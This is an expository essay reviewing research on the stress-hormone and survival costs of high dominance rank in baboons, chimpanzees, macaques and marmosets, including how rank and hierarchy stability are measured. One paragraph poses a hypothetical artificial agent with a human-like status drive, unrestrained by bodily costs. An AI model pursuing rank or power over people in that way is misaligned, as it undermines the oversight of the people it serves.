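# The bodily costs of holding high rank in primates and humans, and whether an artificial agent would lack them

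## High rank, and how its costs are measured

Many animals that live in groups form a dominance hierarchy, an order in which some individuals regularly give way to others. Baboons, macaques, chimpanzees and humans do so, as do many birds, fish and insects. High rank usually brings better access to food and mates, but it can also raise stress hormones, reduce sleep, lead to wounds and shorten life. The severity of these harms depends on the animal's species, its sex and how settled its hierarchy is. To measure them, researchers need to rank the animals by a method that another observer could repeat, and then assess the state of their bodies, usually without catching them.

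### Working out who ranks where

Dominance, strictly, is a relationship between two individuals. Newton-Fisher (2017), in *Modeling Social Dominance*, describes it as the sum of their contests, in which the persistent winner is dominant to the other. The hierarchy appears only when an observer combines all the pairs.

Researchers have watched the baboons of Amboseli in Kenya almost daily since 1971. *A comparison of dominance rank metrics reveals multiple competitive landscapes* (Levy, Zipple and colleagues, 2020) explains how they rank the animals. An observer moving through the group notes quarrels between adults of the same sex. A baboon wins if it displaces the other, or if it makes only aggressive or neutral gestures while the other makes only submissive ones. Each month, the researchers enter the results in a table that lists the same animals in the same order down the side and across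 the top, with winners in the rows and losers in the columns. They then rearrange the order to leave as few entries as possible below the diagonal, where wins by lower-ranked animals over higher-ranked ones appear. The first animal on the list has dominance rank 1 and is the alpha; the second is the beta. Males and females are ranked separately.

This gives an ordinal rank, the animal's place in the order. Some studies instead use proportional rank, the share of the others that an animal outranks, which is 1 − (*r* − 1)/(*n* − 1) for an animal of ordinal rank *r* among *n* animals. A male ranked fifth scores 0 in a group of five males and 0.5 in a group of nine.

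Whether ordinal or proportional rank is the better measure depends on what the animals compete for. Even a large baboon group is likely to have no more than one or two fertile females on any given day, so a male's mating chances depend on how many males rank above him, which is his ordinal rank. Proportional rank should matter more when females compete for food, because a bigger group ranges over more land, and a female who outranks half the others eats about equally well in a group of five or nine. Levy and colleagues tested both measures on 20 traits that earlier Amboseli studies had linked to rank, and one measure clearly outperformed the other for 15 of them. These included seven male traits, all better predicted by ordinal rank, and seven female traits, of which four were better predicted by proportional rank, so the results only partly support the argument about food. Seven of the 20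 links with rank, including the one with stress hormones in males, would have disappeared if the researchers had used the wrong measure. When two studies disagree about whether rank has bodily costs, the choice of measure may be part of the reason.

A second difficulty is that many pairs never quarrel in front of an observer. *Comparable Overall Copulation Rates Yet Rank‐Biased Access to Likely Fertile Females*, a study of wild bonobos, ranked 12 males and 20 females from 201 aggressive encounters. Thirty-two animals make 496 pairs, so at least 295 pairs had no recorded encounter. The study used David's score, which gives more credit for beating an opponent who beats others.

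*Measuring dominance certainty and assessing its impact on individual and societal health* (McCowan, Vandeleest and colleagues, 2022) uses another method, which infers missing ranks from chains of wins through the whole group. If A beats E, and E beats D, then A probably outranks D, even if nobody has seen the two meet. Where the chains conflict, the rank is uncertain. In the captive rhesus macaques studied, ranks were fairly clear at the top and bottom of the order but unclear in the middle. This certainty differs slightly from the stability of a hierarchy, which studies define in different ways.

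### How rank is won

In male baboons, rank comes largely from fighting. Cunliffe (2016), in *The epigenetic impacts of social stress*, notes that a challenge sets off an acute stress response in both the challenger and the holder. Once a male has secured his position, though, he may keep it with little more than eye contact, which is enough to convey the threat. The bodily strain of rank won this way may therefore come in bursts, which a study done in a quiet month would miss.

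A female rhesus macaque usually inherits her rank. Daughters rank below their mothers, so a female born into a high-ranking family starts life near the top without fighting for it. Experimenters can override this by assembling a group of unrelated females one at a time. Cunliffe reports that the later a female joins, the lower she ranks. Her rank then depends on when the experimenters introduce her rather than on her family or strength.

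Chimpanzee males fight too, but a male who could not beat the alpha alone may displace him with the help of an ally. He then has to keep the ally, or at least keep him from joining another male. High rank among chimpanzees therefore also requires time spent grooming supporters and watching rivals' friendships, which a count of fights would leave out.

Humans gain rank through force, inheritance and alliance, and also through prestige. People yield to dominance because the other person can hurt them or take something from them. Prestige brings voluntary deference from people who admire someone's skill or knowledge and hope to learn or profit from it, as when an apprentice listens to a master carpenter without fearing her. They can stop deferring when they no longer admire it. Many human positions combine dominance and prestige. The head of a hospital department can dismiss a junior doctor,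 who may also value her opinion above anyone else's. Evidence about the costs of rank in baboons that fight for it does not automatically apply to people whose rank rests on prestige.

Across social species, McCowan and colleagues find consistent links between high rank and better access to food and mating, more offspring, better offspring survival, and stronger social support. In the bonobo study, males of different ranks mated about equally often overall, but rank affected which males mated when a female was likely to be fertile.

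### The hormonal stress response

Most of the literature on the costs of rank is about glucocorticoids, hormones that the adrenal glands release under physical or social strain. The main one is cortisol in primates and corticosterone in birds and rats.

The response begins in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. When an animal meets a challenge, nerve cells there release corticotropin-releasing hormone (CRH) into small blood vessels that lead to the pituitary gland below. The pituitary then releases the hormone ACTH into the bloodstream. ACTH reaches the adrenal glands, above the kidneys, and their outer layer releases glucocorticoids. These also act on the brain and the pituitary to suppress their own release, so the response normally shuts itself down. *Paraventricular Hypothalamic Mechanisms of Chronic Stress Adaptation* describes this sequence and notes that an anticipated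 challenge, such as a fight, can trigger it as well as an actual one. In humans the adrenals secrete about 20 to 30 milligrams of cortisol on an ordinary day, according to *Stress, hypothalamic-pituitary-adrenal axis, hypothalamic-pituitary-gonadal axis, and aggression*, and may secrete 10 to 12 times as much under stress.

Glucocorticoids take minutes to act, rather than the seconds that adrenaline and related hormones take, because the adrenals have to make them afresh, but they last much longer. They raise blood sugar, partly by releasing stored fuel and partly by stopping most of the body's cells from taking up sugar, which leaves more for the brain. In *Glucocorticoids and "Stress" Are Not Synonymous*, MacDougall-Shackleton, Bonier and colleagues (2019) add that the main effect on energy balance comes 30 to 120 minutes after the stressor begins, so they associate the hormones more with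 recovery than with the immediate response.

A brief rise in glucocorticoids helps the body, but a rise that lasts for months can be harmful and is associated with high blood pressure, infertility and weaker defences against infection. The accumulated burden is usually called allostatic load, which means the total demand on the body from daily life and added challenges, together with the resulting wear. Sapolsky (2021), in *Glucocorticoids, the evolution of the stress-response, and the primate predicament*, describes the extreme case of Pacific salmon. As the fish swim upstream to spawn, they release enormous amounts of these hormones, which destroy the gut and immune system and kill them. Removing the adrenal glands during the journey prevents that death.

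Sapolsky found very little direct evidence that chronic exposure to stress hormones shortens life in wild primates. Two years later, Campos (2023) provided some in *STRESS AND DEATH*. Using 14,173 hormone measurements from 242 wild female baboons, he estimated that a female whose levels stayed very high for her age throughout adulthood would live 5.4 years less than one whose levels stayed in the lowest tenth. The difference is large, but it is a correlation, and hunger or illness could both raise a female's hormone levels and shorten her life.

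### Fear, exertion or hunger

Glucocorticoids, known as stress hormones, mainly help supply the body with energy, and their levels rise when an animal fasts, keeps warm, runs or mates. A high reading therefore may not mean that the animal is frightened or harassed.

Jimeno and Verhulst (2023), in *Meta-analysis reveals glucocorticoid levels reflect variation in metabolic rate, not ‘stress’*, collected experiments on birds and mammals that changed the animals' metabolic rate and measured their glucocorticoids at the same time. Glucocorticoids rose with metabolic rate in 20 of 21 studies, and they rose more where metabolic rate rose more. Jimeno, Hau and Verhulst (2018), in *Corticosterone levels reflect variation in metabolic rate, independent of ‘stress’*, had earlier tested this more directly by exposing captive zebra finches either to a disturbing noise or to cold that raised their metabolism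 by about as much. The noise raised corticosterone no more than its effect on metabolism would predict.

Fear may still add to hormone levels in primates. The direct test covered only one small bird species, and Jimeno and Verhulst expect the link with metabolism to be harder to see in the wild, where activity changes from hour to hour. Sapolsky also describes male baboons who stop grooming when a higher-ranking male is present, even if he makes no threat. These males have higher resting hormone levels than others, whatever their own rank. Hard exercise seems unlikely to explain that difference.

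A high hormone reading in an alpha male has at least three possible explanations. He may be anxious about his rivals, he may be spending a great deal of energy on fights and on guarding females, or he may not be eating enough. Measuring a second hormone, T3, helps to separate these explanations. T3 is a thyroid hormone that falls when an animal runs short of energy, and social stress affects it little.

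### Blood, droppings, urine and hair

Blood samples give the most direct reading of stress hormones, but they are nearly useless for measuring the costs of rank in wild animals. Capture is itself stressful, and *Measures of physiological stress* (Dantzer, Fletcher and colleagues, 2014) puts the limit for taking a baseline sample at about three minutes after capture. Saliva lags blood by some 20 minutes, but collecting it generally requires holding the animal too. Both methods measure short-term hormone levels rather than levels over a month.

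Field researchers therefore mostly work with samples the animal leaves behind, such as droppings. The liver breaks glucocorticoids down and gut bacteria alter the products further, so a dropping contains mainly breakdown products rather than cortisol itself. Their concentration reflects an average over the time the gut takes to pass its contents, so a single dropping is very little help in measuring the response to a particular quarrel. *Beyond Glucocorticoids* gives a range for this delay from about an hour in some birds to more than a day in chimpanzees, and in orangutans it is one to three days. *The cost of associating with males for Bornean and Sumatran female orangutans* examined whether males' company raised females' hormone levels, which required following each female and collecting droppings on at least five days in a row.

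Urine covers a shorter span, roughly the time since the animal last emptied its bladder. It suits questions about a morning's events, if a researcher can be there to collect it. Hair covers a much longer span. As *Cortisol in Saliva, Urine, Feces, and Hair* explains, cortisol passes from the blood into the root of the growing hair, and the shaft encloses it as it hardens. A hair sample may thus hold a record of weeks or months, which makes it attractive for studying long-term wear on the body. However, *Application of Felid Hair for Non-Invasive Tracking of Animal Reproductive Status* notes that the period a sample covers is hard to determine and that results differ between species.

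A single glucocorticoid sample is not safe to interpret on its own. Levels normally peak just before the active part of the day and then decline, they shift with season and pregnancy, and a change of diet can alter what is measured in droppings. Researchers also have to validate the laboratory test for each species. Even an accurate measurement may not show whether an animal is chronically stressed. MacDougall-Shackleton and colleagues cite a review of more than 200 experiments on chronic stress in which glucocorticoids rose, fell or stayed the same about equally often. Dantzer and colleagues report that chronic stress raised levels fairly consistently in droppings, which most wild primate studies rely on, but not in blood.

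### Gross cost and net cost

Even if accurate measurements show that high rank shortens life, it may not be harmful on balance. In an invented example, one male baboon stays in the middle of the order, lives to sixteen and sires three offspring. His brother becomes alpha, dies at fifteen and sires six. The gross cost of the alpha position is one year of life. The net cost is what remains after subtracting the position's benefits. Measured in offspring, there is no net cost, because the alpha sired three more than his brother.

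The cost of high rank depends on the unit used to measure it. Sapolsky stresses that copies of genes in later generations matter to evolution, and length of life does not. Someone concerned with the animal's own welfare, such as a doctor, might prefer to count years of life. Most of the evidence is about gross costs, before any benefits of rank are subtracted. One example is *High social status males experience accelerated epigenetic aging in wild baboons*, which estimates age from chemical marks on DNA.

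The invented case is also slightly unrealistic because the males are brothers who differ only in rank. Wild males who reach the top were probably stronger or healthier to begin with, so comparing them with the rest can make high rank look less harmful than it is. This is why the macaque groups that experimenters assemble are so valuable, even though the animals are captive females whose ranks come from their order of arrival.

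A cost of high rank, whether gross or net, is a limit only if it makes an agent seek less rank, or hold it for less time, than it otherwise would. The alpha who died at fifteen may have pursued his position as hard as he could until the end. An artificial agent with a human-like status drive, meaning whatever in its motivation makes high standing or signs of it rewarding, would have no adrenal glands, wounds or lost sleep. Do the bodily costs of rank restrain the primates that bear them, and if they do, would anything restrain an agent without a body?

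## Stress hormones at the top and the bottom of the hierarchy

The stress of high rank can restrain an animal only if high-ranking animals are under more stress than others. Researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about whether they are, and have found the highest glucocorticoid levels at the top of some hierarchies, at the bottom of others and, in one group of macaques, in the middle.

### The executive monkeys

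The belief that responsibility makes its holder ill owes much to a laboratory experiment on monkeys. In *Avoidance Behavior and the Development of Duodenal Ulcers*, Brady, Porter and colleagues (1958) restrained monkeys in pairs and gave both the same electric shocks. One monkey could postpone the next shock for both by pressing a lever, while its partner had no control over the shocks. The monkeys that could postpone the shocks developed ulcers and died. Brady (1958) presented the result to the general public later that year in *Ulcers in "Executive" Monkeys*, and readers could easily liken the monkey at the lever to an overworked manager.

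According to a later article in Scientific American, the experimenters gave the executive role to the monkeys that learned fastest to prevent shocks with the lever, rather than assigning it at random. Those monkeys may have learned fast because the shocks upset them more, and an easily upset monkey might get ulcers in either role.

The psychologist Jay Weiss later ran a similar experiment on rats and got the opposite result. According to Biosource Software, he assigned the rats at random. Macmillan's *Health consequences of a loss of control* describes three rats. One can switch off a shock to its tail by turning a wheel, another receives the same shocks but can't control them, and the third receives none. The rat with the wheel is no more likely to develop ulcers than the rat that is never shocked, but the helpless rat is more likely to. *Restoring Psychology's Role in Peptic Ulcer* reports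 that in other laboratory work, too, animals with an effective way of coping tended to be less vulnerable to illness after physically matched stressors.

Both experiments varied control over a threat, not rank. The executive monkey did not dominate its partner, and the two never competed. The results therefore apply to hierarchies only as far as high rank brings control. A baboon's rank lets him decide who moves away from a fruiting tree, but it also involves him in fights, which had no counterpart in either experiment.

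### The case that subordinates are the stressed ones

If control protects against stress, the lowest-ranking animals should be the most stressed. Muller, Enigk and colleagues (2021), in *Aggression, glucocorticoids, and the chronic costs of status competition*, call this the stress of subordination hypothesis and trace it to Sapolsky's early work on olive baboons, in which high-ranking males had lower stress hormone levels as long as the hierarchy was stable. According to the hypothesis, subordinates are stressed because they get worse food, which strains the body directly, and because they cannot predict or control when a dominant animal will attack them.

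Feng, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Social correlates of the dominance rank and long-term cortisol levels*, filmed 11 captive adult male rhesus macaques in two all-male groups and measured cortisol in the hair that grew over the same period. Lower-ranking males had more cortisol in their hair (*r* = −0.636, so rank accounted for about 40% of the variation). Low-ranking males also received more severe aggression, and the males who received the most had the most cortisol. The researchers found no link between rank and cortisol among 13 adolescent males.

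Feng and colleagues attribute the difference between the age groups to how strict their hierarchies were. On a scale where 1 means a perfectly strict order, the two adult groups scored 0.80 and 0.77 and the adolescent groups 0.68 and 0.53. But the same team's work on female rhesus macaques contradicts this explanation, because low-ranking females had higher cortisol in the less strict groups, while rank made no difference in the stricter ones. The housing may be a simpler explanation, since free-living macaques do not form groups made up only of adult males. A dominant male in such a group has no females to guard or fight over, which removes much of the strain of high rank in the wild, and a subordinate cannot leave, which makes low rank harder to bear.

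Confinement cannot be the whole explanation, because wild Assamese macaques show the same pattern. *Testing the Challenge Hypothesis in Stumptail Macaque Males* (Cerda-Molina, Borráz-León and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which the lower-ranking males, who receive more aggression, had higher glucocorticoid levels than the dominant males. The paper's own study found a different pattern in 700 droppings from seven captive stumptail males, collected over 20 months in which the alpha and beta never changed. The three middle-ranking males had the highest levels, and the two males above them did not differ significantly from the two below. Cerda-Molina and colleagues suggest that the middle males had the least settled positions. Three animals are too few to establish that, but a researcher who tested only for a steady rise or fall across the ranks could have missed the peak in the middle.

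### Alpha and beta baboons

*Life at the Top* (Gesquiere 2011) reports a much larger test, using nine years of data on 125 adult male baboons in five groups at Amboseli. The researchers measured glucocorticoids and testosterone in 4,543 fecal samples and averaged each male's results by month, which gave 2,432 monthly values. They fitted a statistical model with one term for the steady change in hormone level from each rank to the next and a separate term for being alpha. The model also accounted for age, season, temperature, hierarchy stability and repeated values from the same male.

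Glucocorticoid levels rose as rank fell, much as the stress of subordination hypothesis predicts, except in alpha males. Alphas had higher levels than males ranked 2 to 8, and their levels were statistically indistinguishable from those of males ranked 9 to 14. A researcher who compared only the high-ranking half of the males with the low-ranking half would have concluded that high rank is less stressful, because the other high-ranking males would have outnumbered the alphas.

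The model's coefficient for alpha status was 0.0437 on a logarithmic scale, but the article's main text does not give the base of the logarithm. If it was 10, the usual choice in much hormone work, an alpha's level was 10.6% above what the trend across the other ranks would predict for him (10^0.0437 = 1.106). If it was e, the excess was only 4.5% (e^0.0437 = 1.045). Under either base, each step down the hierarchy added 0.0043, about a tenth of the alpha coefficient, so becoming alpha raised a male's hormones by as much as falling ten places. An alpha's level therefore equals that of a male ranked about eleventh, which agrees with the direct comparison of alphas with males ranked 9 to 14.

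The abstract describes alphas' levels as "much higher" than betas'. After the one-place difference in rank is subtracted, the gap in the model's figures is 9.5% with base-10 logarithms and 4.0% with natural logarithms. The difference is modest, though an alpha male's levels may stay raised for as long as he holds the position.

The gap between alphas and betas is also unlikely to exist only because males with higher stress hormone levels become alpha. Thirty-eight males held both ranks in different months, and their levels were higher as alphas than as betas. The gap also appeared between the alpha and beta of the same group in the same month, a comparison that removes differences in weather and food.

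Gesquiere and colleagues then looked for differences between alphas and betas. They found no support for two psychological explanations, since males ranked close below them challenged alphas and betas at similar rates, and adult females groomed them about equally often. Alphas did expend more effort. They had 17% more agonistic encounters (fights, threats and submissive exchanges) and spent 29% more time in consortships, in which a male guards a fertile female from rivals. The researchers concluded that the burden of being alpha is probably more energetic than psychological.

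That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. Alphas could be more worried than betas even if both are challenged equally often, because an alpha may be more vigilant between challenges, which a count of quarrels would miss. The 2011 study also did not measure how much energy the males spent. Gesquiere returned to the question in 2025 with measurements of the thyroid hormone T3.

The study also tested the leading hypothesis of the time, that high rank raises stress hormones only in an unstable hierarchy. A month counted as stable if the same males held the top three positions in the months before and after it. Glucocorticoids were somewhat higher across the hierarchy in unstable months, but the relationship between rank and hormones did not differ between stable and unstable months (*p* = 0.85 for the interaction). Alphas had higher levels than betas by a similar amount in both, although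 with the data split in two, neither difference quite reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.056 and 0.063).

This null result rests on more than 2,000 monthly values, so it deserves more weight than one from a handful of animals. But the study's definition of stability would count a month as stable even if males ranked fourth to tenth changed places repeatedly, so the result provides little evidence about turmoil lower down. It still suggests that a stable hierarchy does not reduce the extra physical strain of being the alpha.

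### Male chimpanzees

Among the chimpanzees of Kanyawara, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, the physical burden of high rank extends well below the alpha. Muller and colleagues analysed 8,029 urine samples collected from 20 adult males between 1997 and 2017. They used 13,415 encounters to rank the males with Elo ratings, a method from chess in which the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. They then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 for the lowest male to 1 for the alpha, so their measure is a proportional rank, while the Amboseli study used ordinal rank.

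Glucocorticoid levels rose with rank. The coefficient was 0.494, this time on a natural-log scale, so an alpha's estimated level in a stable period was about 64% higher than the lowest-ranking male's (e^0.494 = 1.64). With a standard error of 0.168, the difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to about 128%. The effect of rank also varied considerably between males, and the model's estimate of that variation implies that hormone levels would fall with rising rank in roughly one male in five.

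Being alpha made no difference beyond what rank alone predicted. Instability affected high-ranking males most. The researchers counted the four weeks before any reversal of rank between two adult males as unstable, a broader definition than the one used at Amboseli. During these periods the gap between top and bottom widened to about 85%, while the lowest-ranking males showed no response. The males who changed places were no more affected than others of their rank. Muller and colleagues explain the effect on high-ranking males by the way young males rise. Young males first defeat the weakest adults, often elderly ones, and then work upwards, so a reversal near the bottom threatens the males at the top.

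The presence of a fertile female raised hormone levels by about 19% in males of every rank. The researchers counted only females whose sexual swellings were at their largest and who had given birth before, since adult males show little interest in guarding those who have not. Diet quality had no detectable effect. The researchers had expected a shortage of ripe fruit to affect low-ranking males most, because others displace them from the best trees, but these males seem to have made up the difference with piths and herbs.

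Most of the link between rank and hormones seems to run through aggression. In the model, the alpha was aggressive nearly four times as often as the lowest male and was chased or attacked about a quarter as often. When the researchers added aggression given and received to a model of monthly hormone levels, rank no longer predicted those levels (its coefficient was 0.132 and far from significant). Being chased or attacked had almost five times as large an effect per incident as giving aggression. But males gave aggression about ten times as often as they were chased or attacked, so giving it accounted for more of the variation in hormones.

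Much of that aggression was display. A displaying male runs upright, drags branches, stamps and drums on the buttresses of trees, and sometimes pants afterwards. High-ranking males did this even when the hierarchy was settled and no fertile female was present. Muller and colleagues suggest that this is because chimpanzee communities split into parties that change from hour to hour. An alpha cannot know which alliances other males formed while he was elsewhere, so he reasserts himself when parties meet. A baboon alpha lives in one cohesive group and can keep his rivals in view. This may be why rank is physically taxing for many male chimpanzees at Kanyawara but only for the top male baboon at Amboseli.

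Two other studies of chimpanzees found no relationship between rank and glucocorticoids. One, at Ngogo in the same park, lasted three months and had only one to five samples from each male, too few for a firm conclusion. The other, in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast, provides stronger evidence, with 983 samples from 10 males in two communities over about 17 months. Glucocorticoids rose there during unstable periods and around fertile females, as they did at Kanyawara, but were not related to rank or aggression.

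Muller and colleagues offer two explanations for the Taï result. First, only two or three males in each community were fully adult throughout the study, so an alpha there had few serious rivals. Second, the Taï researchers corrected for diluted urine by dividing each hormone reading by the sample's creatinine, a substance that muscles produce at a steady rate. Adolescents have less muscle and so less creatinine, which makes their corrected hormone levels look higher. If the adolescents were also low-ranking, the correction would have hidden higher stress hormone levels in high-ranking males. Both explanations are plausible, but they come from the team whose finding the Taï study failed to reproduce. The way to check them would be to reanalyze the Taï samples.

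### Sex differences

More than 60 studies have compared rank with glucocorticoid levels in wild primates. According to Muller and colleagues, those that found a difference usually found higher levels in dominant males than in subordinate ones, and lower levels in dominant females than in subordinate ones. The usual explanation is that males gain more offspring from high rank than females do. A high-ranking male can father many more offspring than a low-ranking one, so he benefits from putting a lot of energy into fighting and guarding. In most species a female's rank makes less difference to her number of offspring, and females fight less fiercely over it, so a high-ranking female can get better food without as much strain on her body.

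In a six-year study of female chimpanzees at Kanyawara, dominant females had lower stress hormone levels than subordinates, especially while nursing, when they need the most energy. A later, longer analysis found a negligible link between rank and hormone levels, though it did not look at nursing females separately.

Findings on rank and cortisol in captive female macaques are contradictory. Sanchez, Love and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Lifelong Low Social Status on Inflammatory Markers*, note that some studies of adult females found higher baseline cortisol in subordinates, others found it in dominants, and several found no difference. They followed 27 female rhesus macaques, 13 born to high-ranking mothers and 14 to low-ranking ones, and took blood samples at 6 months, 16 months and 9 to 10 years. Cortisol fell with age, but rank had no effect on it at any age, and the estimated effect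 was close to zero.

The sampling may have hidden a small difference. The researchers drew blood within 10 minutes of entering the enclosure, but Dantzer and colleagues put the limit for a true baseline at about three minutes. Training the older animals to accept the procedure should have helped. More importantly, the two groups differed in other ways despite their equal baselines. When Sanchez and colleagues exposed the adults' blood to a bacterial toxin, cells from subordinate females released more of three immune signalling proteins than cells from dominant females, and less of a fourth. Earlier studies also found that subordinate female macaques had enlarged adrenal glands and were less able to shut down the stress response. Resting cortisol may be a poor guide to how low rank affects these animals.

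Female common marmosets reverse the usual pattern. In these small South American monkeys, usually one pair in a group breeds, and the other members, mostly grown offspring, help carry and feed the young. *Hair Steroid Signatures of Cooperative Breeding in Male and Female Common Marmosets* (Laubi, Glauser and colleagues, 2026) compared breeders and helpers of similar ages in a captive colony, using 101 hair samples from 44 animals. Breeding females had more hair cortisol than breeding males or helpers of either sex. Pregnancy cannot explain the difference, because the researchers took no samples from pregnant females.

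Laubi and colleagues avoid the words dominant and subordinate because roles in a marmoset family depend more on who breeds than on who wins quarrels. Their helpers were mainly the breeding females' own daughters, who may have less to fear from a dominant female than an unrelated rival would. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about rank, but it fits the argument about what each sex stands to gain. A female marmoset's position in her group can decide whether she breeds at all, so she has as much to gain from it as a male baboon has from the alpha position. Caring for young may also raise stress hormones, since breeders of both sexes had higher levels when the group contained dependent infants, though only 11 of the colony's 193 samples came from such groups.

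### Why the findings conflict

Creel (2001), in *Social dominance and stress hormones*, argued that the stress of subordination had received too much attention, since in wild cooperative breeders the dominant animals often have higher glucocorticoid levels. On this view, high rank brings its own stress, and dominants should have higher levels wherever winning and keeping rank takes a lot of effort. The chimpanzees of Kanyawara, alpha baboons and breeding female marmosets fit this prediction, but the rest of the baboon hierarchy does not. Beta males fight and guard mates nearly as much as alphas yet have low levels, and levels rise again towards the bottom, among males who have little rank to defend.

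Aggression also cannot be the only demand on dominant animals. Muller and colleagues describe later work by Creel on grey wolves, in which dominant animals of both sexes had higher hormone levels without being more aggressive. Among African wild dogs, the dominant dogs were more aggressive only in the mating season, but their hormone levels stayed high all year. Reproduction itself may be another demand.

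In *Are subordinates always stressed?*, Abbott and colleagues (2003) compared published cortisol levels in seven primate species with stable hierarchies. Subordinates had relatively high levels in societies where they faced stressors more often and had fewer chances of support from relatives and other companions. Feng and colleagues list results that vary by species and sex. Cortisol was higher in dominants among female common marmosets and cotton-top tamarins of both sexes. It was higher in subordinates among male olive baboons, male squirrel monkeys, male talapoins and female long-tailed macaques. Rank made little difference among female squirrel monkeys and female talapoins.

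This account fits the captive rhesus males, whose subordinates received the most aggression and had no family with them. It may also fit the females that Sanchez and colleagues studied, who were harassed too, although female rhesus macaques normally live among their mothers and sisters. The account fits the top of the hierarchy less well, because it doesn't explain why an alpha baboon should differ from a beta who receives as much grooming and faces as many challenges.

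Subordinate males had higher cortisol than dominant males in both the squirrel monkeys and the talapoins, which fits poorly with the sex difference that Muller and colleagues describe. Many of the older measurements came from captive animals, and captivity may matter here as much as species. Daily feeding by keepers spares dominants some effort, and cages prevent subordinates from keeping their distance. Evidence from captive groups therefore probably understates the bodily strain of high rank in the wild.

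Goymann and Wingfield (2004), in *Allostatic load, social status and stress hormones*, tried to use allostatic load to explain stress hormone levels at both ends of the hierarchy. Besides the daily work of staying alive, a dominant animal must win its rank and then keep it. A subordinate faces threats from others and has poorer access to food, though it may be able to offset these burdens by avoiding dominants or finding allies. Goymann and Wingfield compared the burdens of each rank across species and predicted that whichever rank carries the greater load will have higher glucocorticoid levels.

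On this account, neither high nor low rank is stressful in itself, so hormone levels can be high at both ends of a hierarchy. Gesquiere and colleagues interpret their baboon findings in much this way, attributing high levels in alphas to fighting and mating, and in low-ranking males to having less to eat. The account also fits the evidence that glucocorticoids follow metabolic rate, since much of the load is energy spent. At Kanyawara, the load is greater for dominants, who display constantly, than for subordinates, whose poorer diet adds little to it.

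The account is hard to test because load is hard to measure separately from the hormones it is supposed to explain. If dominant wolves have high levels without fighting more, a defender can say that they must carry some other load. If middle-ranking stumptails have the highest levels, a defender can say that insecurity must be the heaviest burden in that group. The account can therefore be made to fit any result after the fact, which is not the same as predicting it. The lifelong subordinates in the study by Sanchez and colleagues fit it least well, since harassment should have added to their load but their resting cortisol was no different. A fair test would estimate load from energy spent, food eaten and threats received before looking at glucocorticoids.

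Differences in how long high levels last might also reconcile the findings. Cavigelli and Caruso (2015) proposed that dominant males have short peaks during fights and mating but soon return to a low baseline, while subordinates have a high baseline. If so, the dominant males' high readings would be fairly harmless. Muller and colleagues could test this because they had an average of about 400 samples from each male. High-ranking chimpanzees had raised levels even in stable periods with no fertile female present, which counts against the idea in that species. It may still hold for ring-tailed lemurs, whose breeding season lasts between one and three weeks a year. A male chimpanzee can meet a fertile female in any month, so a high-ranking male has no off-season in which to recover.

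## What changes when the hierarchy is unstable

Sapolsky's early work on olive baboons led to the hypothesis, which shaped research for decades, that high rank puts little strain on the body while ranks are settled and a great deal while males are fighting over them. In a settled group, a dominant male knows who will give way to him, and rivals seldom challenge him. When the order breaks down, he has to fight to keep his place, and he has more to lose than the males below him.

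To confirm the hypothesis, stress hormones must rise more in high-ranking males than in low-ranking ones during unstable periods, which statisticians call an interaction between rank and stability. If levels rose equally in every male, instability would be stressful for the whole group, but high rank would be no more stressful, relative to low rank, than before. The Amboseli study found no such interaction. Several other studies did, but they did not all define instability the same way.

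### Definitions of instability

Gesquiere reports that Sapolsky treated the hierarchy as unstable when a high proportion of encounters were reversals, in which a subordinate beats a male who outranks him. Later researchers mostly looked for changes of rank instead, and they disagree about which ranks count. A study of mandrills, large forest monkeys related to baboons, counted changes of alpha, while one of chacma baboons counted changes of alpha or beta.

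An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A group has eight adult males, ranked A to H from highest to lowest, and an observer sees 60 quarrels between them in May. C beats B on 28 May, and D beats B the next day. B gives way to both from then on, so the order in June is A, C, D, B, E, F, G, H. Every other quarrel follows the existing order.

| Animals studied | What makes a period unstable | May in the invented group |
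|---|---|---|
| Olive baboons | Subordinates win a high proportion of encounters | Stable (2 of 60) |
| Mandrills | The alpha changes | Stable |
| Chacma baboons | The alpha or beta changes | Unstable |
| Amboseli baboons | The top three differ from those of the month before or after | Unstable |
| Kanyawara chimpanzees | Any two adult males swap ranks | Unstable |

All five definitions also miss failed challenges to the alpha. If a rival attacks the alpha every day in May and loses every time, no subordinate wins and no rank changes, so May counts as stable, although it could be the most exhausting month of the alpha's year. Some of the stable periods in these studies may include hard defences like these, which would make the difference between stable and unstable periods look smaller than it is.

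### Olive baboons

Sapolsky worked out the hierarchy among his male baboons over seven yearly research periods of three months each. According to Themantic Education's *Key Study*, a teaching page about the project, he darted the males while they were relaxed and did not sample them when they were ill or had just mated or fought, so their blood showed resting hormone levels. In stable hierarchies, subordinates had higher resting levels. *Styles of male social behavior and their endocrine correlates among low-ranking baboons* (1997) adds that under stress their glucocorticoids responded only weakly, while their testosterone fell promptly.

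High-ranking males lost their advantage during a period of the research when rank reversals were common. Themantic Education's account dates the upheaval to 1981, when six males allied to overthrow the alpha, then fought one another for his place. During the struggle, dominant males' cortisol levels were as high as subordinates'.

This is thin evidence for such an influential hypothesis. It comes from a single upheaval, so anything else unusual about that season could have contributed to the result. The dominant males' cortisol also rose only to the subordinates' level, so by this measure high rank lost its advantage but did not become worse than low rank.

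In Sapolsky's 1992 analysis, as Gesquiere summarises it, males had high glucocorticoids when a large share of their encounters were defeats by males ranked just below them. This suggests that the strain comes from a threat to a male's own position rather than from general turmoil in the group. A male rising through the ranks might find the same upheaval much less stressful.

Even when the hierarchy is stable, not all dominant males benefit. Ray and Sapolsky (1992), in *Styles of Male Social Behavior and Their Endocrine Correlates*, found that the hormone profile usually associated with dominance in stable groups appeared only in dominant males with particular styles of social behaviour.

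### Chacma baboons and mandrills

When the alpha changes in a chacma baboon group, males can lose mating opportunities and offspring as well as rank, because a few males often do most of the mating and infanticide is common. Bergman, Beehner and colleagues (2005) describe these conditions in *Correlates of stress in free-ranging male chacma baboons, Papio hamadryas ursinus*. They collected 482 fecal samples from 13 males over 14 months. In that time, an immigrant male seized the alpha position, a resident male rose to alpha, and a young male born in the group rose in rank.

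When the hierarchy was unstable, glucocorticoid levels rose in all males, and males were more aggressive to one another. Low-ranking males had higher levels than high-ranking males in stable periods, but the order reversed in unstable ones. This full reversal, which Sapolsky's baboons did not show, is the clearest support for the hypothesis from wild primates.

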